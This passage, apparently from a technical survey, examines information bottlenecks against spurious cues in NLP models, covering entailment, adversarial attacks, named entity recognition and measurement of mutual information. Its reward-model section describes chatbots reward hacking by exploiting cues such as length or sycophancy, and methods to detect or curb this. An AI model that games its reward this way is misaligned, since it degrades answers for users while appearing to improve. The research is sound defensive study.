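The bottleneck helped when training data were scarce. With 200 training examples, VIBERT beat ordinary BERT by 0.7 to 4.1 percentage points on two inference datasets and two sets of reviews. With 6,000 examples, its results ranged from 0.5 points worse to 1.1 points better. One would expect this pattern if the bottleneck mainly suppressed accidental correlations, which are more common in small samples. The link between negation and contradiction in SNLI, by contrast, persists in large samples.

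In the more relevant test, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained models on 6,000 pairs from SNLI or MultiNLI and tested them on 15 other inference datasets, some from quite different sources. VIBERT did better than BERT on 13 of the 15 in each case, by an average of 5.5 points after SNLI training and 3.8 after MultiNLI training. They tuned the settings for each target dataset on its own labelled development data, which gave the method some information about the new distribution. But weight decay, a standard regularization method, gained only about 1 point in the same comparison, so tuning alone is unlikely to account for the difference.

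The evidence is mixed on whether VIBERT improved because it stopped using surface cues. In one test, the researchers froze the trained BERT and VIBERT encoders, gave them hypotheses without their premises, and trained a new classifier on each encoder's output to predict the label. On SNLI development data, the classifier was right 53.7% of the time with BERT's encoder and 36.7% with VIBERT's, close to the 33% expected from guessing. VIBERT's encoder seems to have kept little of the information that predicts the label from the hypothesis alone.

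If compression removes surface cues, VIBERT should have gained most on the "hard" parts of SNLI and MultiNLI, which contain the pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. The gap between the full test set and its hard part shrank from 14.8 points to 13.5 after training on SNLI, but grew from 13.0 to 13.5 after training on MultiNLI. VIBERT did better on both hard parts, but these results give little evidence that it stopped using the hypothesis cues.

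The two results are compatible. The new classifier learned from noisy samples of the representation, whereas VIBERT predicts from the mean, without noise. The classifier also used representations of hypotheses alone, but VIBERT was trained on sentence pairs, so the representation of a full pair may still contain the cue. Hard pairs may also be difficult for other reasons, in which case the gap would remain even for a model that used no cues.

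Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues conjecture that a bottleneck removes shortcuts because deeper features take less information to encode. They reason that shortcuts must be redundant with deeper features, since the task can be solved without shortcuts, and that it probably takes many superficial features to replace a few deep ones. This assumes the 95% version of the toy example. If the cue is more reliable than anything else the network can extract, the same reasoning implies that the bottleneck would keep the cue.

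An ablation, a test with one component switched off, suggests that compression accounts for only part of VIBERT's improvement over BERT. Setting β to zero removes the penalty on information but keeps the extra layer. On three small datasets, this version kept between about half and four fifths of the improvement. There is no such comparison for the 15 transfer tests, so how much compression contributed to the improvement on those tests is unknown.

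### Resistance to altered words

*Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) tested a similar design against deliberate attacks. One attack, TextFooler, replaces the words that matter most to a classifier with words of similar meaning until the classifier's prediction changes. It could alter up to 15% of the words.

| Dataset | BERT, original text | With bottleneck, original text | BERT, attacked | With bottleneck, attacked |
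|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film review sentences) | 93.2% | 93.3% | 25.3% | 37.6% |
| AGNEWS (news topics) | 94.5% | 94.2% | 9.1% | 68.6% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 91.5% | 91.5% | 0.8% | 52.2% |

The improvement is large, with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered text. Compression itself seems to contribute, because robustness on SST-2 increased as Zhang and colleagues raised β from zero. Robustness fell again at higher values, and by β = 5 the codes for positive and negative sentences had moved close together. The researchers suggest that the bottleneck had begun to remove useful features as well by then.

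They also measured how much each word contributed to a prediction. In one sentence, the model with the bottleneck gave more weight to "joyless", while plain BERT gave some weight to "perhaps" and "the". Words like "perhaps" are nearly irrelevant to sentiment, so a penalty on input information should remove them first.

Such attacks are still a poor proxy for the failure of a spurious cue, where the word stays the same but its link with the label changes. A model could be robust to every synonym swap and still treat negation as a sign of contradiction.

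### The case for keeping redundant features

In *Information Retention via Learning Supplemental Features*, Xie and Li (2024) argue for almost the opposite policy, that a model should use as much label-relevant information as it can. They would include even information that adds nothing on the training data, because a redundant feature may become useful when the data change.

Their illustration is a dataset of six items with four numbers each. The label is true if the first two numbers add up to 2 and false if they add up to 3. The third and fourth numbers predict the label less reliably, so a bottleneck would keep the sum and drop the rest. If the first two numbers of a new item add up to 4, a model that kept only the sum has no basis for an answer, even though the third and fourth numbers both indicate "true".

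To build a model that keeps such features, Xie and Li split BERT's representation into two halves. They first train one half in the usual way, with a bottleneck. They then mask the 5% of words that most affect its loss. Finally, they train both halves together, with a penalty on the second half for information that is in the original text but missing from the masked version. This pushes the second half towards evidence that the first half makes little use of. The model averages the two halves' outputs to make a prediction.

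Trained on 50 IMDB reviews, BERT was right 66.6% of the time, VIBERT 68.9%, and Xie and Li's model 75.5%. With 1,000 reviews, the figures were 88.7%, 88.8% and 89.4%.

The ablations suggest that compression still helped. With 50 reviews, Xie and Li's model scored 73.6% without the penalty that steers the second half towards neglected evidence, and 71.3% without the bottleneck. Compression therefore contributed more than the penalty, which was meant to preserve redundancy, and their best model uses both. They expected the version without the penalty to perform much like VIBERT, but it scored almost 5 points higher, so having two separate halves probably helps in itself. The standard deviation between runs with 50 reviews was 2 to 3 points, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

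A transfer experiment supports their argument more directly. They trained each model on the full set of Yelp reviews, froze it, and fitted a simple classifier to its representation using 1,000 labelled examples from another dataset. On SST-2, accuracy was 86.5% with BERT's representation, 83.9% with VIBERT's and 88.2% with Xie and Li's. VIBERT was also slightly behind BERT on IMDB and a five-grade version of SST, but ahead on the other four new tasks. VIBERT's lower scores indicate that compression for one task can discard information a similar task needs. But each new classifier was trained on labels from the new dataset, so it could relearn which features to use, which isn't possible when a model is applied to unfamiliar data without such labels.

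Whether redundancy helps under shift depends on which features fail and whether they fail together. If three cues each match the label 90% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 97% of the time. If one cue becomes useless on new data, the vote is still right 90% of the time, whereas a model that had kept only that cue would drop to 50%. But if the cues are "not", "never" and "nobody", and all three are linked with contradiction because of how the same crowd workers wrote the examples, new writers could break all three links at once and reduce the vote's accuracy to 50%.

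In the toy example with F at 95%, keeping C can also either hurt or help, even though the training distribution is the same in both cases. If C stops predicting the label, keeping it alongside F raises the loss from 0.286 to 0.496 bits. If F fails instead, perhaps because the new sentences are full of technical terms the network can't interpret, keeping C lowers the loss from 2.198 to 1.140 bits.

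### Losing the signs of unfamiliar data

Compression may also remove the information a system needs to recognise that an input is unlike its training data. *Domain Feature Collapse* proves a version of this for an idealised bottleneck. If all the training data come from one domain, such as images of colon tissue, the features that mark the domain do not help separate the classes. A fully compressed representation therefore contains none of them, and the model cannot use them to tell a tissue sample from a photograph of a street number.

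The experiments used 11 image datasets, each from a single domain. A common way to detect foreign images, meaning those from outside the domain, is to reject images the classifier is unsure about. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, a network fine-tuned on colon tissue also accepted 53% of foreign ones. A detector using features from a general-purpose image model without fine-tuning accepted practically none. But the general features were worse for detecting unfamiliar classes within the same domain. The paper therefore recommends using one representation to check the domain and another to classify.

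These networks were trained with the ordinary classification loss, without an explicit bottleneck, and the paper acknowledges that it never measured whether the domain information was gone. One of its results suggests that much of it remained. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input lies from the training examples, relative to how much they vary in each direction. Using this distance on the same fine-tuned network's representation let through only 12.5% of the foreign images. So for colon tissue, much of the failure came from the confidence score, which did not use information that the representation still contained.

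### Bottlenecks in reward models

Most recent work on bottlenecks and cues in larger language models concerns reward models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. Developers then train a chatbot to produce answers that score highly. If the reward model has learned a shortcut, the chatbot will exploit it, and its scores will rise while its answers get worse, which researchers call reward hacking. Length is the best-known cue, because preferred answers tend to be longer.

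Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, added a bottleneck to the reward model to filter out such cues. They define the penalty as I(X;S|Y), the superfluous information in the representation S, though in practice they compute the same KL term as Alemi and colleagues. To test the method, they used a model with 7 billion parameters in place of a human judge. They trained smaller reward models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, on its rankings, then trained a chatbot against those reward models. With an ordinary reward model, the larger model's score for the chatbot eventually fell while the reward kept rising. With the bottleneck, both rose throughout training, even when Miao and colleagues reversed a quarter of the rankings.

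That is good evidence that compression helps with noisy labels. A network can fit random reversals only by memorising details of particular answers, which a bottleneck penalises. A preference for length is different, because length predicts the rankings. The simulation can't properly separate this preference from the true one, because it would have counted any bias the judge had towards long answers as true preference.

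Engineers could also use the bottleneck to detect reward hacking during training. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), which extends the same method, reports that reward-hacked answers lie far from ordinary ones in the compressed representation, again measured by Mahalanobis distance. They stand out even though compression supposedly hides unfamiliar inputs, perhaps because a chatbot that games the reward exaggerates the features the reward model has kept.

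Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, object that general compression cannot guarantee the removal of a bias, since nothing in the objective refers to the biased attribute. They charge for information about a named attribute b instead:

maximise I(prediction; prompt and answers) − λ I(prediction; b)

During training, a second network learns to predict b, for example which answer is longer, from the reward model's internal state, and the reward model learns to make this prediction harder. Li and colleagues applied the method to length, formatting and sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy). They reported better results than earlier debiasing methods on reward-model and chatbot benchmarks.

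In the toy example, the content feature F can be selected alone if the penalty applies only to the information Z carries about the cue C. When F matches the label 75% of the time, it carries 0.119 bits about C, while C carries one bit about itself. Once λ exceeds about 0.47, the best choice is F alone, which the general bottleneck never selected.

However, F shares information with C, so a large enough λ (about 1.6 here) would remove F as well. Correcting a reward model for length can similarly remove useful information when a longer answer is really better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that two length corrections lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) notes that attempts to disentangle length often overcorrect, and sets the narrower target that length should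 not affect the reward among equally correct answers.

The direction of length bias can vary. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), ordinary reward models for mathematical reasoning gave markedly lower scores to longer answers. The paper's method, which learns separate representations for causal and non-causal factors, made the scores much less sensitive to length.

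Removing one cue may also lead the reward model to rely on another. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting for length can shift the reward model toward sycophancy or a confident tone, which also help predict human preferences. Redundancy is a drawback here because a model that loses one cue can use others.

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) tested a much narrower representation than any of these. Its reward model takes as input only an answer's scores on a rubric, a list of describable behaviours, and learns a weight for each behaviour. The preference labels came from Gemma, a Google language model, guided by the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. That constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, yet the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive. Reducing each answer to a short list of scores did not remove the cue, because sycophancy was on the list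 and predicted the labels. The remedy was to require weights of at least zero for behaviours that people judged desirable and at most zero for those they judged undesirable.

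## Why do taggers memorise names, and does removing superfluous information help?

Engineers must know which cue to suspect before they can penalise it. In named entity recognition, the obvious suspect is the name itself, because a tagger that relies on memorised names cannot recognise out-of-vocabulary (OOV) entities, which are names in the test data that never appeared in the training data.

### What taggers learn from names

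Lin and colleagues compared familiar and new names on ACE2005, using a BERT tagger whose final layer, a conditional random field (CRF), makes neighbouring labels fit together. For people, the tagger's precision (the share of its person labels that were correct) was 88.03% on mentions that appeared in the training set and 75.40% on those that did not. Its recall (the share of actual person mentions it found) was 92.90% on familiar mentions and 85.20% on new ones. For organisations, precision was almost the same on familiar and new mentions (73.51% and 72.77%).

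Wang and colleagues cite these figures as results on CoNLL 2003, a standard dataset of news stories, but they come from ACE2005. Unlike CoNLL 2003, ACE2005 labels pronouns and descriptions as well as names, so a word like "he" counts as a familiar mention of a person. Some of the gap may exist because pronouns are easy to label.

Lin and colleagues then made the names meaningless by replacing each one, in both the training and the test data, with a random string of words. They used the same string wherever a name occurred, so "Putin" might become "the united" throughout. Over all types, precision on familiar mentions hardly changed, from 83.37% to 82.47%, so the tagger can memorise arbitrary strings. Precision on new mentions fell from 72.97% to 38.29%. Much of the tagger's success on new ordinary names must therefore come from their form, such as a first name followed by a surname, or a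 place name ending in "Street".

In another version, every occurrence of a name got its own random string, which made memorising names useless. Precision on new mentions was 49.40%, compared with 38.29% when each name kept the same string throughout. Lin and colleagues conclude that repeated names lead a tagger to memorise them and neglect the context. That is plausible, but the two figures cover different mentions. When every occurrence has its own string, practically all test mentions are new, including easy ones that would otherwise have been familiar. The lower figure covers only the 42% or so of test mentions that don't appear in the training set, and those may be harder.

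### How much the context reveals

Agarwal, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions*, built some taggers that used only the word and others that used only its context. They scored the taggers by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here out of 100. On CoNLL 2003, a network that used both the word and its context scored 91.0. A lookup table that gave each word its most frequent training label scored 67.7, and a network that used only the context scored 59.8.

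BERT scored 80.3 when given only single words and 51.6 when Agarwal and colleagues hid the word and left the context. However, they hid words only during testing, so BERT had not been trained to tag hidden words.

These results don't by themselves show that taggers should use context more. Agarwal and colleagues took 200 words that the context-only network had mislabelled, blanked them out, and asked people to infer each word's type from the rest of the sentence. The majority answer was right for 23.5% of the words and wrong for 55.5%, and the remaining 21% had no majority answer. These words were harder than ordinary text because they were all network errors. Still, the results show that many sentences don't give enough context to identify the type, and in those sentences the name is the best evidence a tagger has.

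Context can also be a spurious cue. About a third of the organisations in the CoNLL test set appear in sports results such as "France 0 Italy 1", where the numbers indicate that the names are teams. Agarwal and colleagues also tested on Wikipedia sentences, which contain no such lines. The context-only network trained on CoNLL scored 30.2 on them, about half its CoNLL score, while the lookup table fell from 67.7 to 39.8. The network's knowledge of context therefore transferred no better than memorised words.

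### MINER on one sentence

Wang and colleagues designed MINER to make a tagger keep the context and the general form of a name while dropping the particular name. Their example sentence is "Berlin is wonderful in the winter".

MINER starts from SpanNER, a span classifier that labels every run of up to four words with either an entity type or "not an entity". This sentence has 18 such runs, and the correct label is "location" for "Berlin" and "not an entity" for the other 17. BERT computes a vector for each word from the whole sentence, and the classifier describes a run by the vectors of its first and last words and a learned vector for its length. The description of "Berlin" therefore already mixes the name with its context.

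A bottleneck layer, the same kind of noisy encoder as in the variational bottleneck, then turns the description of the run into a code z of 50 numbers, which is the classifier's only input.

The program then makes a second sentence by replacing the name with another of the same type from the training set, such as "Iceland is wonderful in the winter". Call the two sentences x₁ and x₂ and their codes z₁ and z₂. As with the two views of Federici and colleagues, the information in z₁ splits into a part shared with x₂, I(z₁;x₂), and a part specific to x₁, I(x₁;z₁|x₂). The shared part includes "is wonderful in the winter", the capital letter, and the fact that the word names a place. The specific part includes the spelling of "Berlin" and the fact that Berlin is a city in Germany. MINER adds one term to the loss for each part.

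The term for shared information is contrastive:

L_shared = −E[g(z₁,z₂) − log Σ exp g(z₁,z′)]

Here g is a small network that scores how well two codes match, and the sum runs over codes z′ from other examples. The loss falls when the code for "Berlin" matches the code for "Iceland" better than it matches the codes z′. Lowering the loss raises an estimate of I(z₁;z₂), which cannot exceed I(z₁;x₂). Such estimates have an upper limit that depends on the number of other examples.

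The term for specific information penalises any difference between the distributions of the two codes, p(z₁|x₁) and p(z₂|x₂), which are p and q below. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with their average, m:

D_JS(p‖q) = ½ D(p‖m) + ½ D(q‖m)

If one coordinate of the code is centred on +1 for "Berlin" and −1 for "Iceland", with a standard deviation of 0.5, the divergence is about 0.91 bits. It drops to zero if swapping the names no longer affects the coordinate. A coordinate that records the phrase "in the winter" can have the same value in both sentences, in which case it adds nothing to the divergence.

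The full loss is

L = L_base + γ L_shared + β L_specific

where L_base is the ordinary classification loss. The weights are small. On a set of tweets, MINER did best with β = 0.001 and γ = 0.0001, and larger values of either lowered the score.

### What MINER gained

Wang and colleagues compared MINER with SpanNER and with two simpler additions to SpanNER. One adds a plain variational bottleneck without swapped sentences. The other uses data augmentation, training the ordinary classifier on equal numbers of original and swapped sentences. All four models in the table use BERT-large, and the scores are F1.

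| Test set | SpanNER | Plain bottleneck | Data augmentation | MINER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNUT2017 (new and unusual names, social media) | 51.83 | 51.60 | 52.29 | 54.52 |
| BioNER (biological terms) | 73.78 | 73.41 | 75.85 | 77.03 |
| TwitterNER (tweets) | 71.57 | 71.19 | 73.69 | 75.26 |
| CoNLL with misspelt names | 81.83 | 83.49 | 81.73 | 87.09 |
| CoNLL with unseen names | 64.43 | 70.12 | 69.6 | 78.03 |

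MINER did best on all five. On the three collections of natural text, it beat SpanNER by 2.7 to 3.7 points and data augmentation by 1.2 to 2.2. Wang and colleagues do not report the spread between training runs, so the smallest of these differences are uncertain.

The gain on CoNLL with unseen names is much larger, 13.6 points over SpanNER and 8.4 over data augmentation. Both altered CoNLL sets come from the robustness-testing toolkit described in *TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021), and several of its developers also worked on MINER. The toolkit makes the unseen-name set by replacing each name in the test sentences with one that is not in the training data. MINER uses nearly the same operation in training, but with familiar names as the replacements. The test shows that the tagger copes with new names in familiar kinds of sentences. But it leaves those sentences, including the sports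 results, otherwise unchanged, so it cannot reveal whether a tagger relies too heavily on CoNLL's contexts.

Wang and colleagues write that a plain bottleneck brings no significant improvement, and on natural text it did slightly worse than no bottleneck. On CoNLL with unseen names, however, it gained 5.7 points without training on any sentences with swapped names, about as much as data augmentation gained. General compression can apparently reduce reliance on names, but the benefit appeared only in the artificial tests.

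The ablation study adds MINER's two extra terms separately.

| Test set | Neither term | "OOV" term only | "MI" term only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNUT2017 | 51.83 | 52.57 | 53.91 | 54.52 |
| BioNER | 73.78 | 75.23 | 74.22 | 77.03 |
| TwitterNER | 71.57 | 73.78 | 73.32 | 75.26 |

Wang and colleagues label the terms "OOV" and "MI" without saying which is which, but the order of their discussion suggests that "OOV" is the contrastive term. Either term alone improves on SpanNER, but data augmentation is the fairer comparison because it uses the same swapped sentences. Each term alone did worse than data augmentation on BioNER and about the same on TwitterNER. Only the combination clearly beat data augmentation on all three sets. Wang and colleagues report no ablation for the CoNLL tests, where MINER gained most.

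### Why a lookup table can pass

The divergence term discourages a tagger from recording a name in z, but it doesn't stop the tagger from using the name to choose the type. A tagger could retrieve the type of "Berlin" from memory and put only the answer, "location", into z. Its code for "Iceland" would be the same, so the divergence term would be zero. If every name in the training data has one type, this tagger retains no superfluous information, because z contains nothing about the text beyond the label. But it relies entirely on memorised names, so it can't classify a name it has never seen.

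The contrastive term encourages the tagger to use context. A training batch will usually contain other locations, and a code that contained only "location" would match them as well as it matches "Iceland". A code that also records "is wonderful in the winter" can pick out the right sentence. But that phrase is superfluous in the original sense, because the label does not account for it. One of MINER's two terms therefore rewards the tagger for retaining information that a plain bottleneck would penalise, so MINER's success is better evidence for keeping context than for removing superfluous information in that sense.

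The divergence term also has a mathematical gap. Wang and colleagues prove that a KL divergence is an upper bound on the name-specific information, but they train with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which never exceeds 1 bit. If z encoded which of 1,000 equally common names a sentence contained, the name-specific information would be almost 10 bits, so the divergence in their loss cannot be an upper bound on it.

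This is not fatal, because both divergences are zero exactly when swapping the name leaves the distribution of the code unchanged. But for the coordinate centred on +1 and −1, the KL divergence is 11.5 bits and keeps growing as the centres move apart. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is already close to its maximum and barely changes, so minimising it does little to bring very different codes together. The original two-view loss of Federici and colleagues avoids this by averaging the KL divergence in both directions.

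### The swap decides what is superfluous

As with any second view, people decide what counts as superfluous by choosing what to vary. If Wang and colleagues had kept "Berlin" and varied the context, the same two terms would have trained the tagger to keep the name and discard the context.

Smaller choices matter too. In the code for MINER, Wang, Dou and colleagues (2022) first compile a list of important substrings that the swap must not change, and a list of entities and their "neighbors". The switch ratio is 0.5 in all their published commands, and they recommend adjusting β and γ for each dataset. These choices are reasonable, since an ending like "Street" is useful evidence about new names, but they come from people's knowledge of how names work.

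MINER treats whatever the swap leaves unchanged as shared information, whether or not it is reliable. In "France 0 Italy 1", the swap changes the teams but not the scores, so MINER encourages the tagger to keep a pattern that is common in CoNLL and absent from Wikipedia. Most swaps also preserve capital letters, a cue that fails when people type in lower case. *FLUKE* (2025), which tests how small changes to a text affect language models, found that almost all the models it examined except BERT relied heavily on capitalisation to recognise names or their types.

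The swap can also discard useful information. The words "is wonderful in the winter" could describe a city, a hotel or a person, and the name "Berlin" shows that the subject is a city. Wang and colleagues assume that each of the two sentences is sufficient to infer the label. That holds for "Iceland", but not for every name. In CoNLL, "Philadelphia" is often an organisation, because sports reports use city names for teams. If the swap replaced "Berlin" with "Philadelphia", the original sentence would contain evidence about the type that the new one lacked. The two views would then not be mutually redundant, and the divergence term would penalise the tagger for keeping that evidence.

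Lin and colleagues give a similar example from social media, a post saying that La La Land is great. Only someone who knows the film can tell what kind of thing the post is about. Titles of films, songs and books can be almost any phrase, so neither the form of the name nor a short context may be enough to show what it refers to.

### Adding context without compression

If MINER works mainly by making the tagger use context, supplying more context directly should also help. *Mitigating Out-of-Entity Errors in Named Entity Recognition* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested this with S+NER, which has no compression term. S+NER gives the span classifier an extra vector for the whole sentence, computed by averaging BERT's word vectors. During training, it also pulls this vector towards the representations of true statements such as "Milan is a location entity" and away from those of false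 ones such as "Milan is a person entity".

With the same BERT-large encoder, S+NER scored higher than MINER on all five test sets, including WNUT2017 (58.27 versus 54.52) and CoNLL with unseen names (83.52 versus 78.03).

Without the true and false statements, the sentence vector brought SpanNER to 53.21 on WNUT2017, 77.51 on the biological terms and 74.48 on TwitterNER. MINER scored 54.52, 77.03 and 75.26 on the same sets, so a simple average of word vectors achieved much of what its two information terms did. BERT's vector for "Berlin" already depends on the whole sentence, so the classifier may have had the information about context but lacked easy access to it. S+NER does not solve the problem, however. Jiang and colleagues re-divided the tweets to vary the share of new names, and both its score and MINER's fell as that share rose.

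### New names and larger models

Larger language models are pretrained on far more text, so a name missing from the labelled training data may still have appeared in their pretraining text. Agarwal and colleagues raised this issue for older word vectors, which place "Austria" near "Germany", so that training on one name is almost equivalent to training on both.

The errors that Zhan and colleagues analysed fit this explanation. They fine-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and the best, LLaMA 3.1 8B, scored 93.85 on CoNLL 2003. Missed names made up 13.7% of its errors, compared with 45.5% for a BERT tagger. LLaMA found "Marcello Cuttitta", which the BERT tagger missed, and Zhan and colleagues credit its broader world knowledge. That knowledge can also mislead the model, which labelled "Permian" in "Permian cash prices" as a location, although CoNLL's rules class such derived words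 as miscellaneous. Names given the wrong type made up 38.2% of its errors, compared with 29.0% for the BERT tagger. Zhan and colleagues did not score familiar and new names separately, so the high overall score does not show that the model tags new names as well as familiar ones.

*Padārtha*, the Sanskrit benchmark, does separate them. Its text is the *Mahābhārata*, an ancient epic, and its test set was designed to include many verses with rare names. The table shows recall when the taggers choose among five broad types.

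| Tagger | Familiar names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| MuRIL (a BERT-style model for Indian languages), fine-tuned | 80.6% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 81.8% | 25.1% |
| Gemma-4-12B, fine-tuned | 77.0% | 27.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B, given examples in the prompt | 59.3% | 26.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, given examples in the prompt | 86.3% | 67.2% |

The two rows for Gemma are the most informative because they compare the same model with and without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised recall by 17.7 points on familiar names and by 0.7 on new ones. Precision also rose, from 48% to 79%, but nearly all the additional names the model found had appeared in training.

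Gemini did much better on new names without any fine-tuning. *Padārtha* acknowledges that the epic may have been in Gemini's pretraining data, in which case some of the "new" names were not new to it. *LLMs are Better Than You Think* (2025) compared two methods of prompting GPT-4o with examples and found that the one guided by the training examples' labels did better on both familiar and unseen names.

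Familiar names can cause errors too. The *Padārtha* test set contains 1,227 mentions whose correct type differs from the type that name usually has in the training data. On these, the fine-tuned language models chose a wrong type about 27% to 33% of the time, at least as often as they chose the right one.

The researchers also trained one classifier on the names alone and another on the contexts alone. On the test set, the names-only classifier predicted types worse than a classifier that ignored the text, while the contexts-only classifier did better. They conclude that context is the primary signal. But about half the mentions in the test set were forms that did not appear in the training data, so the names-only result may reflect how poorly memorised names transfer more than how much someone who knows a name can infer from it.

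## Can these quantities be measured in a trained network?

Claims about what a model discards are difficult to check. VIBERT and MINER have noise built in, so I(X;Z), the information that the representation Z holds about the text X, has a definite, finite value, even if nobody can compute it exactly. An ordinary fine-tuned classifier always computes the same vector for the same text, so its I(X;Z) can be exactly the same before and after training.

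### Networks without noise

Suppose a test set contains 10,000 different sentences, all equally likely, and a classifier turns each into a different vector. The sentence determines the vector, so H(Z|X) is zero and

I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X) = log₂ 10,000 − 0 = 13.3 bits

I(X;Z), the mutual information between the input and its representation, is the same for a classifier that relies on negation words, one that compares meanings, and one whose weights are still random. If each sentence has one of two equally common labels, all three representations have 1 predictive bit and 12.3 superfluous bits. With continuous inputs, I(X;Z) is typically infinite, because specifying a real number exactly takes infinitely many bits and a network without noise can preserve them.

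Text is discrete, so the first case applies if the model gives different texts different vectors. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that decoder-only transformers, such as GPT-2 and Llama, almost always do. The vector at the last token is a smooth function of the weights, and the weights that give two particular prompts the same vector form a set of zero volume. Random initialization has zero probability of landing in that set, and gradient descent does not lead into it. The researchers also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with the same vector. They reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, without error, from the internal states of GPT-2 Small at every token.

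The proof does not cover models like BERT, which read in both directions. In the models it covers, Z retains every property of the text, including negation words, names and punctuation. Training can still change how far apart two texts lie in the representation, and so how easily later layers can use their differences.

### The choice of noise

Researchers can get a value that changes during training by adding noise to Z when they measure it, or by rounding its coordinates into bins. The value then depends on the amount of noise or the width of the bins.

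Suppose one coordinate records the negation cue as +1 or −1. With added noise of standard deviation 0.5, it carries 0.91 bits of information about the cue. Dividing the coordinate by 10 and multiplying the weights applied to it by 10 leaves the network's predictions unchanged, but with the same noise the coordinate carries only 0.03 bits. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) use this kind of rescaling in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* to show that two networks can generalise identically and still differ in measured information.

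Comparisons between layers have the same problem. In Nikolaou and colleagues' tests of Llama-3.1-8B, the representations of the two closest prompts were 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. Noise of about 0.1 would make them indistinguishable in the first layer but not in the last. The measured information could therefore seem to grow with depth, although every prompt has a distinct representation in both layers.

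### Does training compress representations?

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, reported that networks compress their inputs even when training does not penalize them for retaining information. They trained small networks to give a yes-or-no answer for each of 4,096 patterns of 12 binary inputs, and sorted each unit's output into 30 bins. The hidden layers gained information about the label early in training, then lost information about the input for most of the remaining time. They attributed this loss to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using a few examples at a time, and believed the loss was largely why deep networks avoid overfitting. If so, ordinary training would remove superfluous information without an added penalty.

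Saxe and colleagues reproduced the loss of information and traced it to the units' activation function, tanh, which flattens out at −1 and +1. As the weights grow, most outputs fall in the two outermost bins, so a unit whose outputs once filled many bins holds only about 1 bit. When they switched to ReLU, a common activation function with no upper limit, the information kept rising. When they kept tanh but narrowed the bins near −1 and +1, the loss disappeared in most layers. With bins as fine as the computer's numerical precision, most layers stayed at 12 bits (log₂ 4,096) throughout training.

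Tanh networks compressed just as much when every update used the whole training set, so randomness was not the cause either. Compression also did not ensure good generalisation, since tanh networks trained on 30% of the data overfitted while they compressed.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, added a small amount of random noise to the output of every hidden unit as part of the network, so that I(X;Z) describes the network rather than the method of measurement. A digit classifier made about 50 errors on the validation images with or without the noise. In the small tanh network, I(X;Z) fell during training because the vectors for inputs of the same class moved so close together that the noise made them hard to distinguish. Goldfeld and colleagues conclude that the earlier binned measurements had also tracked this clustering,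 since the true mutual information in the networks being measured could not have changed.

They also found a network that did well without clustering. Constraining the weights removed nearly all the compression, and test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% for the unconstrained network.

Clustering reveals little about shortcuts, because a classifier that groups sentence pairs by negation and one that groups them by meaning can both form two tight clusters. In the toy example, I(X;Z) is 1 bit whether the representation Z keeps only C or only F.

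Saxe and colleagues' last experiment is more useful here because it measured information about particular inputs. They trained a linear network on 100 inputs, of which 30 affected the label and 70 were noise. Total information about the input did not fall, but information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose and then fell. A total can therefore hide the removal of irrelevant details. However, these 70 inputs were unrelated to the label, so the experiment does not show what happens to a cue that predicts the label.

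Later results vary with the network and the estimator. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports compression using different measurement methods. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites evidence that ReLU networks can compress when part of the input is irrelevant to the task, and that VGG16, a larger image network, has both a fitting and a compression phase.

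### Why changing β may change nothing

Even if these quantities could be measured exactly, the bottleneck's penalty weight, β, would still pose a problem. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) shows that raising β does not gradually exchange prediction for compression when every input has only one label. Most training sets meet this condition, even when annotators would disagree about a text's label, because the same text rarely appears twice.

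Z cannot hold more information about the label than it holds about the text, or more than the label's entropy. So for any β between 0 and 1,

I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z) ≤ (1 − β) I(Z;Y) ≤ (1 − β) H(Y)

A code that records only the label reaches this maximum for every such β. All these values of β therefore give the same point, where the code fully predicts the label and contains no superfluous information.

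In the toy example, different values of β selected different features because C and F left some uncertainty about the label. A network that can also distinguish individual training texts could rely on the negation word, memorise the exceptions and, like a tagger that looks up names, encode only the label in Z. On the training set, it would score as well as a network that interprets every sentence correctly.

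Kolchinsky and colleagues tested their argument on handwritten digits. The usual objective produced only three kinds of solution: no compression, one tight cluster per digit, and a single cluster containing everything. Replacing I(X;Z) with its square let them reach solutions in between, with 6 clusters at one setting and 3 at another. The squared penalty controlled how much information the network kept but not which distinctions it kept, so the groupings were arbitrary and varied between runs. In one run with three clusters, the digit 1 had its own cluster, 7 had another, and the other eight digits shared the third.

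### What a sample can establish

Some estimators have a built-in maximum. A contrastive estimator, like the one behind MINER's term for shared information, has to pick out the true partner of a code from K candidates. In its standard form, the estimate is

log₂ K − average loss

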